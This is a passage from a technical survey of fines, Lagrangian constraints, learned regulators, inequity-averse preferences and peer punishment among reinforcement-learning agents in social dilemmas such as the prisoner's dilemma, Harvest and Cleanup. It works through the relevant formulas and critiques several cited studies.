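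### Missed defections and false accusations

So far the designer has detected every defection and never fined a cooperator. Suppose instead that the detector flags a defection with probability *q* and wrongly flags an act of cooperation with probability *f*. A defector then expects to lose *pq* and a cooperator *pf*, so the fine adds only the difference, *p*(*q* − *f*), to the cost of defecting. Cooperation is dominant only if

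$$p\,(q-f) > 2$$

With *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, the fine must exceed 4. A fine of 3 would be enough with perfect detection, but here it turns the game into chicken. If the detector flags cooperators as often as defectors, no fine works.

Economists who study law enforcement reached the same conclusion about people. In their dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit Ivan Png with emphasising in 1986 that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. Missed violations lower the expected fine for breaking the law, while false convictions raise the expected fine for obeying it. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) write that, in the standard theory, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. The same holds in the formula above, where raising *f* by 0.1 weakens deterrence as much as lowering *q* by 0.1.

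The two errors affect cooperators differently. At a fine just above 4, with *f* = 0.3, each cooperator loses more than 1.2 per round to false accusations, so mutual cooperation gives it less than 1.8 instead of 3. If *f* rises to 0.4, the fine must exceed 5 and cooperators lose more than 2, leaving them with less than the 1 they would get from mutual defection without fines. This loss may not matter if the fine is only a training signal, because the group still collects the full original reward, but it does matter if agents can leave the game. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities.

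Their theory also gives a reason to doubt that fines should stop every defection. If the chance of detection is fixed, they set the fine at the harm done divided by that chance. A person then breaks the rule only when the gain exceeds the harm to others. In the prisoner's dilemma this fine still deters defection, because a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 and the other player loses 3. In a more complex game it could allow a violation whose gain exceeds its harm, such as an ambulance taking another driver's turn at the one-lane bridge.

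Gary Becker's 1968 argument for checking rarely and fining heavily transfers poorly to learning agents. He argued that authorities can save money this way because a risk-neutral person responds to the expected fine. Detecting 80% of defections and fining 3 gives an expected fine of 2.4, and so does detecting 1% and fining 240. But a reinforcement learner has to experience the fine to learn from it. With 1% detection, it has about a 60% chance of defecting 50 times without being fined. When it is fined, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 5 for defecting lowers that estimate to −19 in one update, and afterwards it defects only when it explores. A single false accusation could lower its estimate for cooperating by a similar amount.

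### Setting a price or setting a limit

A designer rarely knows the gains from defection in advance. One response is to fix the penalty weight *w* by guesswork, train the agents, see how often they defect, and try again. Here a defection counts as a penalty of 1, so the weight is itself the fine. The alternative is to state how much defection is acceptable and adjust the weight during training until the agents keep to it. This is the Lagrangian method, and the adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. Its update rule is

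$$w_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; w_t + \beta\,(\hat{C}_t - d)\}$$

where $\hat{C}_t$ is the measured rate of violations, *d* the limit and β a step size. The weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, though never below zero. If β is zero, the weight stays where it started, which makes a fixed penalty a special case.

In *Position* (2025), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue for adjustable penalty weights whenever a requirement is not negotiable. A fixed weight determines only how much a violation counts, so the level of compliance depends on everything else in the problem. In their example, a neural network must have at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding an acceptable fixed weight by repeated bisection took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. They add that a stated limit can be checked,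 while somebody who lowers a penalty weight can pass it off as routine tuning. They do not object to fixed weights for soft preferences. Their examples come from deep learning in general and involve no interacting agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the method can find a sufficient fine without the designer knowing the payoffs. Suppose a learner always plays its best response against a partner that always cooperates, with a limit of zero and a step size of 0.4. The learner defects every time, so the weight rises by 0.4 per update. After six updates the weight reaches 2.4 and stays there because the learner stops defecting.

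A limit above zero works less neatly. Suppose the designer tolerates defection 10% of the time and uses a step size of 0.5. The weight rises by 0.45 per update until it passes 2, when the learner stops defecting. It then falls by 0.05 per update until it drops below 2, and the learner defects every time again. Over a long run the learner defects in a tenth of the updates, as the designer asked, but its policy at any given moment is to defect either always or never. Ramirez and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a one-variable problem where every fixed weight leads to either ignoring the limit or overshooting it. The Lagrangian method solved that problem, provided the rule for adjusting the weight included enough damping.

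Detection errors affect the method too. If a detector wrongly flags 30% of cooperative acts, the measured violation rate stays at 30% even when everybody cooperates. If the limit is 10%, the weight would grow without end, and cooperators would receive ever larger fines.

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates a deeper problem with several agents, using a very small game. Two agents each choose A or B and receive the same reward: 3 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and 2 if they differ. Choosing B together also incurs a cost of 1, and the average cost may not exceed one-half. Suppose the cost is multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the reward. For any weight below 1, the best choice is for both to play B, which breaks the limit. Above 1, both playing A is best. At exactly 1 the two tie, so the agents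 may comply or may break the limit every time. No weight leads the agents to the best permitted policies, in which each plays B about 71% of the time, both play B in half of all rounds, and the average reward is about 3.09.

A single controller choosing for both agents could toss a coin between "both A" and "both B", earn 3.5 on average and meet the limit exactly. The method therefore has a firm theoretical basis for one agent but not for several that randomise separately. Alatur and colleagues propose a procedure without weights. The agents start from policies within the limit, each computes a better policy that is also within it, and only the agent with the most to gain switches. This procedure provably reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, but it requires the agents to coordinate, which independent learners do not do.

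### Dividing a penalty among the agents

When a limit applies to the whole group, the designer must also decide how much of the penalty each agent pays. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, keep the update rule above for a shared weight *w* and give each agent *i* a share $\rho_i$ of it. With *N* agents and a shared cost *c*, agent *i* learns from

$$r_i' = r_i - N\,w\,\rho_i\,c$$

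The shares add up to 1, and equal shares give every agent the ordinary penalty *wc*. The motivating example is two delivery robots approaching a narrow corridor, one with an urgent package. Either robot can satisfy a rule against collisions by yielding, but the total loss is smaller if the one without the urgent package yields. Under fairly strong assumptions about the payoffs, changing the shares provably moves the agents between equilibria that have the same cost but can differ in total reward.

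Their program learns the shares during training. It makes several copies of the current agents, trains each copy briefly and measures the original reward that results. It then shifts the shares in the direction that should raise this reward, discards the copies and resumes training. They tested it on three buildings sharing an electricity supply, an inventory network with 400 agents, Harvest with seven agents, and four simulated cars.

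| Task | Limit on shared cost | Cost: equal → learned shares | Total original reward: equal → learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 28.76 | 28.44 → 28.73 | −16,870 → −14,510 |
| Inventory (the stricter of two limits) | 20.35 million | 21.51 → 21.30 million | −596.3 → −591.4 million |
| Harvest | 68 | 33.2 → 36.8 | 42.7 → 50.3 |
| Cars | 1.00 | 1.017 → 0.890 | 49.7 → 64.3 |

The buildings gave the clearest result. In the run that Cao and colleagues examined closely, two buildings were too cold and the third tended to be too warm. The program gave the cold buildings shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and the third 0.218. The cold buildings then cooled less, which saved electricity and improved comfort. Separate weights for each building did not achieve this, because all three weights started equal and responded to the same total cost. They therefore stayed equal, and the results exactly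 matched those with equal shares.

The other tasks are less convincing tests of enforcement. In the inventory network, both versions still broke the stricter limit. In Harvest, the cost was about half the limit. A Lagrangian weight falls towards zero when the cost is below the limit, so the gain there provides little evidence about making agents comply. Most results also come from three training runs, or six for the cars, and vary widely between runs.

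### A regulator that learns the rules

The Lagrangian method adjusts the fine but leaves the rule to the designer. In *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning*, Cheang, Brandão and Sichman have another learning agent, which they call a regulator, set both the rule and the fine. They argue that some systems need a regulator because agents may not care about others and may be unable to punish each other safely, as with self-driving cars in traffic.

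In their experiment, five agents take turns consuming a shared resource, up to 1,500 units each time. After every round of five turns, the resource *R* grows by

$$\Delta R = 0.3\,R\left(1-\frac{R}{50{,}000}\right)$$

Growth peaks at 3,750 units when the resource stands at 25,000, so the group can sustainably take 750 units per agent per round. If everyone consumes the maximum, the group takes 7,500 and soon exhausts the supply. At regular intervals, the regulator observes how much is left and how recent growth compares with recent consumption. It then sets a consumption limit *l* and a fine multiplier *m*. An agent that consumes *c* units, more than the limit, pays

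$$\text{fine} = (c-l)(m+1)$$

The regulator's own reward is proportional to the group's total consumption over the period.

Without the regulator, the agents depleted the resource early in every episode. They did the same at first with the regulator, but around episode 500 it learned to lower the limit, and the agents began to keep to it. Total consumption per episode then rose towards the theoretical maximum of 750,000 units. All the agents used standard learning algorithms, with no built-in concern for the group.

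The fine formula helps explain why this worked. An agent over the limit keeps *c* − (*c* − *l*)(*m* + 1), which equals *l* − *m*(*c* − *l*). Each extra unit reduces its reward by *m*, so for any multiplier above zero, the most rewarding amount to take in that turn is exactly the limit. Cheang and colleagues built a sufficient fine into the rules, so the regulator mainly had to find a good limit. Because the fine grows with the excess, an agent already over the limit also has a reason not to take more. Polinsky and Shavell call this marginal deterrence, and a flat fine would not provide it.

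Cheang, José and Sichman ran a follow-up, *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, with ten runs per condition. They fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator choose only the limit. All four values make overconsumption unprofitable, yet the agents tended to settle at higher total consumption with multipliers of 2 and 3 than with 0.5 and 1. They suggest this is because a larger fine gives a stronger learning signal. If so, a fine that just exceeds the gain from overconsumption may be too small for agents learning from noisy experience. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable benefit.

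A regulator that revised the rules every 50 steps did better than those that acted every 200 or 500 steps, partly because the resource could collapse before the slower regulators responded. The 50-step regulator reached about 600,000 units on average, though consumption fell by about a third near the 4,000th episode, which the researchers tentatively attribute to unstable training.

These experiments use one simple environment in which the fine applies to every violation and nothing else. The five consumers share a single policy, so the results do not show how a regulator would handle agents that learn different strategies or learn to conceal their consumption. Cheang and colleagues warn that a badly designed regulator could itself lead the group to a bad outcome.

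### A formula for the smallest sufficient penalty

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) gives a formula for the penalty a designer needs. Its framework records what the agents do and raises an alarm when their behaviour drifts towards breaking a rule. It then estimates each agent's share of responsibility and deducts a proportional penalty for the next *H* steps. Repeat offenders get a "policy patch", a small program that blocks the forbidden actions.

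Let *w* be the penalty weight per step, *g* the most an agent can gain per step by breaking the rule, and *a* the permitted rate of false alarms. Alqithami's theorem requires *wH* to exceed *g*, and then puts the long-run share of violations at no more than

$$\eta = \frac{aH}{wH-g}$$

He gives the smallest penalty that achieves a chosen η as

$$w_{\min} = \frac{g+aH}{H\eta}$$

This does not follow from the theorem. Solving the first equation for *w* gives

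$$w = \frac{g}{H}+\frac{a}{\eta}$$

which is smaller whenever η is below 1. With his settings of *H* = 25 and *a* = 0.05, a gain of 2 and a target of 10% violations, the published formula gives 1.3 and the corrected one 0.58. If the theorem holds, the published value is therefore sufficient but more than twice as large as necessary.

The theorem also has a problem, because its condition compares the penalty over the whole period with the gain from a single step. An agent that breaks the rule at all 25 steps gains up to 50 and loses at most 32.5 under the larger of the two penalties. Alqithami's proof sketch compares gains and penalties over the same period, but that comparison requires *w* to exceed *g*. In this example the penalty would have to be above 2, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma with perfect detection.

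He tested the framework in 87,480 simulation runs on a resource-sharing game and a public goods game. It produced fewer violations than ordinary learning in 96% of the 324 settings, with a median reduction of 11.9% and almost no change in total reward. However, the penalties do not seem to have caused this improvement. In the resource-sharing game, he also tested the penalty and the policy patch separately, and compared them with a version of the Lagrangian method.

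| Share of violations | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 0.519 | 0.752 | 0.700 |
| Framework, penalty only | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.708 |
| Framework, policy patch only | 0.411 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Full framework | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Penalties alone made essentially no difference, and the patch accounted for the whole improvement. Alqithami acknowledges that patching produced most of the improvement, but he also concludes that local penalties are enough to control violations, which his own comparison contradicts. The comparison does not refute the case for large fines, because he does not report whether the penalties exceeded what the agents gained by breaking the rule.

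Alqithami also describes his penalty as a form of potential-based shaping and says that it makes undesirable equilibria "strictly sub-optimal". These claims conflict because potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium, including the undesirable ones. His framework deducts a penalty after each alarm and never refunds it, so it lacks the potential-based form and its guarantee. A designer who wants a fine to remove mutual defection has to give up that guarantee and show separately that the new equilibria are better.

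## The case for building a dislike of unequal outcomes into agents

A fine on defection works only if somebody can recognise defection. That is simple in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Harvest it means deciding how many apples an agent should have left behind. A penalty for receiving less or more reward than the others avoids that decision, because it depends only on the agents' rewards. On this view, the penalty should be a preference the agent carries into every game, so that no regulator has to watch it.

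The idea comes from behavioural economics, where Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for a preference they called inequity aversion. This preference helps explain results such as those of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. A selfish player would give nothing, but Hughes and colleagues note that most people give between 10% and 50%.

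### Two weights and a fading total

The formula has a weight α for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity) and a weight β for earning more (advantageous inequity). As Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write it for a group of *N* agents, agent *i* learns from

$$r_i' = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

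In a one-shot game, *e* is each player's reward. The first sum adds up how far *i* is behind each richer agent, and the second adds up how far *i* is ahead of each poorer one. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the two terms to envy and guilt.

In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different times. An agent that eats an apple now would look richer than one that ate an apple a moment ago, although they have earned the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals that fade:

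$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\,e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade. Demir and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.89 one step later and about 0.32 after ten steps. Each agent needs access to every other agent's smoothed reward at every step.

### Inequity aversion in the prisoner's dilemma

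With the payoffs used so far, a lone defector earns 5 more than its partner. The shaped reward for each player is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −5α |
| **Defect** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

An agent facing a cooperator does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting once β reaches 0.4. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives the general threshold as (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*), which is 2/5 here. The β term has the same effect as the previous section's fine on lone defectors only, with the fine set at 5β.

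It also has the same weakness. Two defectors earn 1 each, so there is no inequality to penalise, and either one would drop to −5α by cooperating alone. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium whatever the weights are. Raising α makes lone cooperation worse. If β is above 0.4, cooperating is the best response only when the partner cooperates with a probability above

$$\frac{1+5\alpha}{5\alpha+5\beta-1}$$

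With β at 0.6, that threshold is 50% when α is 0, 86% when α is 1 and 96% when α is 5. An agent that strongly dislikes falling behind therefore cooperates only when it is nearly certain that its partner will too.

Plain altruism would encourage cooperation more strongly than inequity aversion in this game. Hashidate's main model adds a fraction of the partner's reward to the player's own. If that fraction is above two-thirds, cooperation becomes dominant, meaning it is the better choice against both a cooperator and a defector. Inequity aversion cannot achieve this, because two defectors already receive equal rewards.

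Hughes and colleagues searched over weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the one-shot game, those weights give a lone defector 4.75 and a lone cooperator −25. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gains 1.75 against a cooperator and 26 against a defector. Going by the table above, agents would not cooperate, so the cooperation that Hughes and colleagues observed needs another explanation.

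### The 2018 experiments

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest and tested the two aversions separately. Each helped mainly in one game.

| | Averse to earning more (β) | Averse to earning less (α) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Much higher group reward, if most of the group is averse | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement when all five are averse | Large improvement, even with one averse agent in five |

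In Cleanup, two of the five β agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste while the group collected many apples. An agent that is ahead can close the gap by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others to eat, and agents learn this quickly by trial and error. In Harvest, an agent has to leave some apples uneaten instead. Whether it is ahead at a given moment depends largely on where the apples happen to be, so the penalty is a poor guide to which ones it should leave.

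In Harvest, a single averse (α) agent could change the behaviour of others by using the fining beam on those that took too much, and the group then harvested sustainably. However, the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained, so the number of apples eaten rose far more than the total reward.

### Why such small weights could work

The one-shot table leaves out the smoothing, which penalizes an agent for the same lead many times. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one agent defects once against a cooperator and then both cooperate. The defector's lead of 5 is multiplied by 0.891 at each step, and the penalty at each step is β times the remaining lead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties add up to about 8.5 times the first one. At β = 0.05 the total is 2.12, slightly more than the 2 the agent gained by defecting. At this rate of fading, β = 0.05 is just large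 enough to deter a single defection, even though it is only an eighth of the weight needed in the one-shot game.

The α term helps in a different way, by giving an agent a reason to punish others. A selfish agent has no motive to give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent. Suppose an agent with α at 5 and β at 0.05 has a smoothed reward of 0, and its only partner has 2. If it does nothing, it loses 10 at that step for being behind. If it fines the partner, it loses 1 and the partner loses 50. The agent is then 47 ahead and loses another 2.35 for that, so its total loss is 3.35 instead of 10. A large α does only harm in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because agents there cannot fine each other.

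Timing also seems to matter. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents struggle mainly to connect an act with its much later consequences for the group. An agent that overharvests gets its apples at once and suffers the shortage hundreds of steps afterwards. The inequity penalty arrives while the agent is still overharvesting, so it works as an early warning. To test this, they delayed the penalty for β agents in Cleanup and α agents in Harvest, and the benefit disappeared in both cases. A moderate delay changes the total penalty only a little, so it should have mattered less if the preference worked mainly by changing which policies earn the most. The result therefore suggests that the preference worked largely by making cooperation easier to learn.

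One proposed reason why β agents must make up most of the group is that an agent incurs a separate penalty for each agent poorer than itself. A defector among many cooperators therefore incurs a large penalty, while a defector among other defectors incurs almost none. This means the penalty can sustain cooperation once several agents have started to cooperate. Early learning tends to produce several cooperators in Cleanup but defectors in Harvest.

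### A retest in 2026

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained the same kind of agent with a newer learning algorithm and found the agent much less reliable. Their version of Cleanup also had five agents. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents harvested no apples in any of the trial runs used to choose the weights, so the researchers had only weak penalties to choose from.

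Mohamed and colleagues blame the smoothed rewards, which count only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned the river, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Similarly, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes the agents in its inequity-averse baseline as backward-looking.

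Results were worse in Harvest, where the total reward of a seven-agent group averaged −1,935 over eight runs because the agents nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Hughes and colleagues also saw heavy losses to fines, but their agents still did better than selfish ones. The two studies differ in group size, learning algorithm and choice of weights, so it is hard to say which difference matters. At the least, the benefit in Harvest depends on details that a designer would have to get right.

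The proposed fix has each agent look ahead by adding to another agent's smoothed reward an estimate of what it would expect to earn in that agent's position. An agent cleaning beside a recovering orchard then no longer looks poor. Mohamed and colleagues also removed the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then used the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what they saw and did.

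In Cleanup, this version worked well. Each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the average agent earned about 270. The poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest in the group with the original preference. But this version failed when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map. An agent's estimate then depended on which part of the map another agent could see, and the agent making the estimate reacted to gaps that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation.

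### When agents have unequal opportunities

So far every agent has earned the same reward for the same act, so a gap in rewards is a rough sign that some agent has taken more than its share. Demir and colleagues dropped that assumption in a version of Harvest where five of the ten agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. The beam in this version removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine.

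With α at 3 and β at 0.05, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. This is less surprising given the size of the penalty. If all ten agents ate apples at the same steady rate, a low-reward agent's penalty for being behind would be roughly 30 times its reward from apples. The formula does not fully explain why these agents stopped, since each apple they ate would have narrowed the gap. A likely reason is that they struggled to learn the effect of their own actions when a large penalty depended mostly on what other agents did.

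Demir and colleagues also tested the angle-based preference from the first section, with equal rewards as the target. With this preference, low-reward agents kept moving, but they aimed the beam at high-reward agents in particular. Removing a richer agent from the game reduced the reward gap, so the preference for equality gave low-reward agents a reason to attack agents that might have been cooperating.

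Their main correction measures each agent against its own past range before comparing it with the others. If $L_i$ and $H_i$ are the lowest and highest smoothed rewards that agent *i* has had so far, its rescaled reward is

$$\frac{e_i - L_i}{H_i - L_i}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. They illustrate the correction with a prisoner's dilemma in which the rewards are years in prison, counted as negative numbers. One prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, they serve 5 and 3 years. On the raw numbers the defector is worse off than its victim, so the formula would charge the cooperator for being ahead. After rescaling, the defector is at 1, the top of its range, and the cooperator is at 0. Mutual cooperation puts both at 0.67, and mutual defection puts both at 0.33.

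They made two more changes. The first multiplies both weights by a number for each type of agent, so that agents with more influence on the game care more about inequality. In Harvest, the number is 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward agents, which raises α from 3 to 12 and 18, and β from 0.05 to 0.2 and 0.3. The rescaled gaps are never larger than 1, so these weights are less extreme than they look. The second change lets agents rely on what nearby agents tell them instead of on everyone's current rewards.

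With all three changes, both types of agent kept harvesting, fired less and left more apples for later. The corrected preference also helped in Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour lowers that player's reward. There, agents that earned different amounts per coin learned to collect only coins of their own colour. All three changes were made together in these comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rescaling.

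The rescaling compares each agent with its own past, which removes misleading differences between agents but can also hide real deprivation. An agent that others have always kept away from the apples has a low maximum, so a slightly better moment than usual can bring its rescaled value near 1. It would then look well off, although it has earned very little.

Mohamed and colleagues tried a milder asymmetry in Cleanup, in which two of five agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1. None of the preferences they tested led the group to take account of this difference. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the rest and ended with about twice the reward. Whether that is fair depends on whether fairness concerns apples or rewards, which the designer has to decide because the formula does not determine it.

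### Taking the weight from human data

The weights in all these studies come from trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure one instead. They used data from 40 people who regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100 while choosing between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely results, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves. Mehta and Shah estimated that a partner's bad result lowered a person's happiness by 1.118 points more when that person had made the choice than when the partner had, and they used this number as a guilt weight.

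Mehta and Shah then trained two agents on a similar game, in which the agents take turns choosing for both over 20 rounds. If the chooser picks the lottery and the partner receives less than the lottery's average payment, the chooser loses *w* times the shortfall. This preference is narrower than inequity aversion because it penalises letting a partner down, regardless of who ends up richer. They compared four values of *w*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how closely the agents' share of safe choices matched that of the human participants. The divergence is zero for a perfect match.

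| Guilt weight *w* | Share of safe choices | Divergence from humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.4717 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.3097 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.0153 |
| 1.118 (fitted) | 0.459 | 0.0012 |
| Human participants | 0.484 | – |

Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can set the size of a social penalty, but their evidence is weak. The fitted weight has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with any value from about −13 to 16, including zero, which would mean no guilt. They acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. The units also don't match, because the weight measures points of happiness per bad result but multiplies an amount of money in the game.

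The close match in the last column does not show that 1.118 is the right size for the guilt penalty. People chose the safe option 48.4% of the time, so an agent that ignored the payments and tossed a coin would score about 0.0005, better than the fitted weight. Each condition also had only one training run, so the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance. The experiment does show that a larger guilt penalty made these agents more cautious on a partner's behalf.

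### Whether other agents can exploit the preference

An agent that gives up reward to avoid getting ahead may be easy to take advantage of. Hughes and colleagues describe their own β agents as "quite exploitable" and point out that cooperation required every agent in the group to share the preference.

The game of chicken shows how this can happen, and it resembles Cleanup in that greed is the only motive to defect. Suppose one driver has β at 0.5 and α at 0. If the other driver gives way, driving on is worth 2.5 to the first driver and giving way is worth 3. If the other drives on, giving way is worth 1 and crashing 0, so giving way is the first driver's dominant strategy. A selfish opponent can therefore drive on every time, earning 4 and leaving the first driver 1.

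An aversion to being behind offers some protection. With α at 0.5 as well, giving way to a driver who drives on is worth −0.5, so the averse driver would rather crash, and a selfish opponent can no longer count on it to give way. But then no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the selfish driver drives on, the averse one does too. The selfish driver then does better by giving way, the averse one responds by giving way as well, and the selfish driver goes back to driving on.

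In the prisoner's dilemma, a β agent that knows its partner will defect also defects. The partner therefore cannot exploit it for long, but cooperation ends. One selfish player is enough to make mutual defection the only equilibrium, however strong the other player's preference is. Hashidate reaches a related conclusion, that cooperation between altruists can depend on what each believes about the other's altruism. Even a player whose belief favours cooperation may defect if it has too little confidence in that belief.

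Hughes and colleagues also built small games in which one agent could press a button to give its apples to another. The β agents pressed it even when this could only reduce their own reward. In a similar game, α agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained none themselves. The researchers present both behaviours as matching how people act in laboratory experiments. An opponent could exploit either behaviour by appearing poor. That is impossible in these simulations because the environment supplies everyone's true rewards, but agents that reported their own earnings would have a reason to understate them.

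An inequity-averse agent can still free-ride if its β is too low. *Role Play* (2024) trained an adaptable agent to play Cleanup with various partners, including an inequity-averse one with a low β. That partner stayed in the orchard and harvested, while the adaptable agent learned to do the cleaning.

Altruistic preferences can lead to an even more uneven division of work. Mohamed and colleagues trained a group in which every agent gained when the others did well. This group produced the most apples in Cleanup (1,530), but its poorest agent earned nothing and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The inequity-averse group with the look-ahead produced about 12% less and shared both the work and the apples almost equally. Every agent in each of these groups had the same kind of preference, so the comparison shows how the agents treat one another but not how they would fare against a selfish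 newcomer.

One response is to let the preference depend on the partner. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents give rewards to one another and adjust the amounts to the relationship they infer with each partner. The paper reports that this supported cooperation while limiting exploitation. Another response is to let agents learn when to punish, as the next section describes. An agent with fixed α and β can do neither, and if it keeps losing to selfish agents, its owner has a reason to set both to zero.

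## The case for letting agents penalise one another

The penalties described so far come from a designer, who either fines an act or builds a preference into each agent. The agents in the game can also punish one another. An agent harmed by a defection often notices it first, and can respond without a central authority that watches everyone. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) give the example of self-driving cars from competing companies, which share the road with one another and with human drivers. The companies may be unwilling or legally unable to publish their cars' reward functions, and people cannot publish theirs, but any driver can honk at another.

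### When punishing pays

Punishing usually costs the punisher something, so a self-interested agent should do it only if the future gain from changing the other agent's behaviour exceeds that cost. Suppose two agents keep defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and earn 1 each per round. One of them can fine the other at a cost of *c* per fine, and after *n* fines in a row the other would cooperate for good. Mutual cooperation would then give the punisher 3 per round, a gain of 2. With a discount factor γ, punishing pays if

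$$\frac{2\,\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} > \frac{c\,(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the discounted gain from round *n* onwards, and the right side is the discounted reward the punisher gives up to impose the fines. If γ is 0.9 and the punisher gives up 1 unit of reward per fine, punishing benefits it as long as the partner gives in after ten fines or fewer. If a single fine is enough, the punisher could give up almost 18 units to impose it and still benefit.

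Fines may quickly lead a simple learner to cooperate. Suppose a partner has a learning rate of 0.1, estimates of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and updates that ignore future rounds. A fine of 3 lowers its reward for mutual defection from 1 to −2. After four fines, its estimate for defecting falls just below 0, and it starts to cooperate.

The punisher can then cooperate too, or it can keep defecting and earn 5 per round from a partner whose expected reward is 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. One agent's power to fine can therefore support exploitation as easily as cooperation, unless its partner can fine it back. Among sellers, the threat of retaliation can also keep prices high, which a later section covers.

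Independent learners do not weigh the reward they lose by fining a partner against the benefit of the partner's better behaviour later. Their update rule counts the loss against fining immediately, but the partner behaves better only many updates later. Tang and colleagues report that adding a punishing action to standard independent learners often fails to produce cooperation in sequential social dilemmas.

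### Why each agent leaves punishment to others

When there are more than two agents, even one that understands the benefit of punishing has a reason not to do it. In a common version of the public goods game, each of five players can put 1 unit into a pool, which is tripled and split equally. Each contribution gives every player 0.6, so the contributor loses 0.4. Suppose one player contributes nothing, and a fine that costs 1 unit to impose would make it contribute once. The other four players would gain 2.4 between them, but the one that imposed the fine would gain only 0.6 and lose 1, so each of the four does best if another one punishes.

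The problem gets worse as the group grows. With 50 players, a contribution returns only 0.06 to each player, so an agent that gives up 1 unit of reward to punish someone needs 17 further contributions from that player to recover it. Defection is also harder to notice in a large group. Ordinary self-interested agents have no inequity aversion to motivate them to punish.

### Paying the fine to the punisher

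In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021), Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien tried to solve this second dilemma by making punishment profitable. At every step, their program pairs the agents at random. Each agent chooses its own move and may also name a move to fine. If its partner makes the named move, the fine passes from the partner to the agent. If the partner makes a different move, there is no fine, so an agent loses nothing by naming a move.

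The first experiments used pairs of Q-learners. In the prisoner's dilemma without fines, some runs ended in mutual defection. With a fine of 2, compared with a gain of 0.5 from defecting, the agents consistently learned to cooperate after about 500 steps.

They then ran a public goods game with 32, 64 and 128 agents. With fines, cooperation rose above 90% at every group size, while groups without fines had low and unstable rates. Larger fines produced more cooperation. The fines ranged from 20 to 300 and a contribution was 1, but the group totals they report suggest that they multiplied all the payoffs by the number of agents. If so, defecting in the largest group would gain 126, compared with the fines of 60, 150 and 300 they tried there.

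### Fining cooperators for profit

These rules let agents fine cooperation as well as defection. An agent earns the most by fining the move its partner is most likely to make, which in a cooperative group is cooperation. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, Schmid and colleagues found that about 50 agents cooperated and fined defection, about 10 cooperated and fined cooperation, and about 4 defected and fined cooperation. Since about 60 of the 64 cooperated, fining cooperation would have earned roughly 150 per step and fining defection roughly 10, so most agents gave up about 140 per step.

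This makes the cooperation look fragile. In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to each kind of behaviour leads on to the next:

| What the other agent does | Best reply |
|---|---|
| Cooperates and fines defection | Cooperate and fine cooperation |
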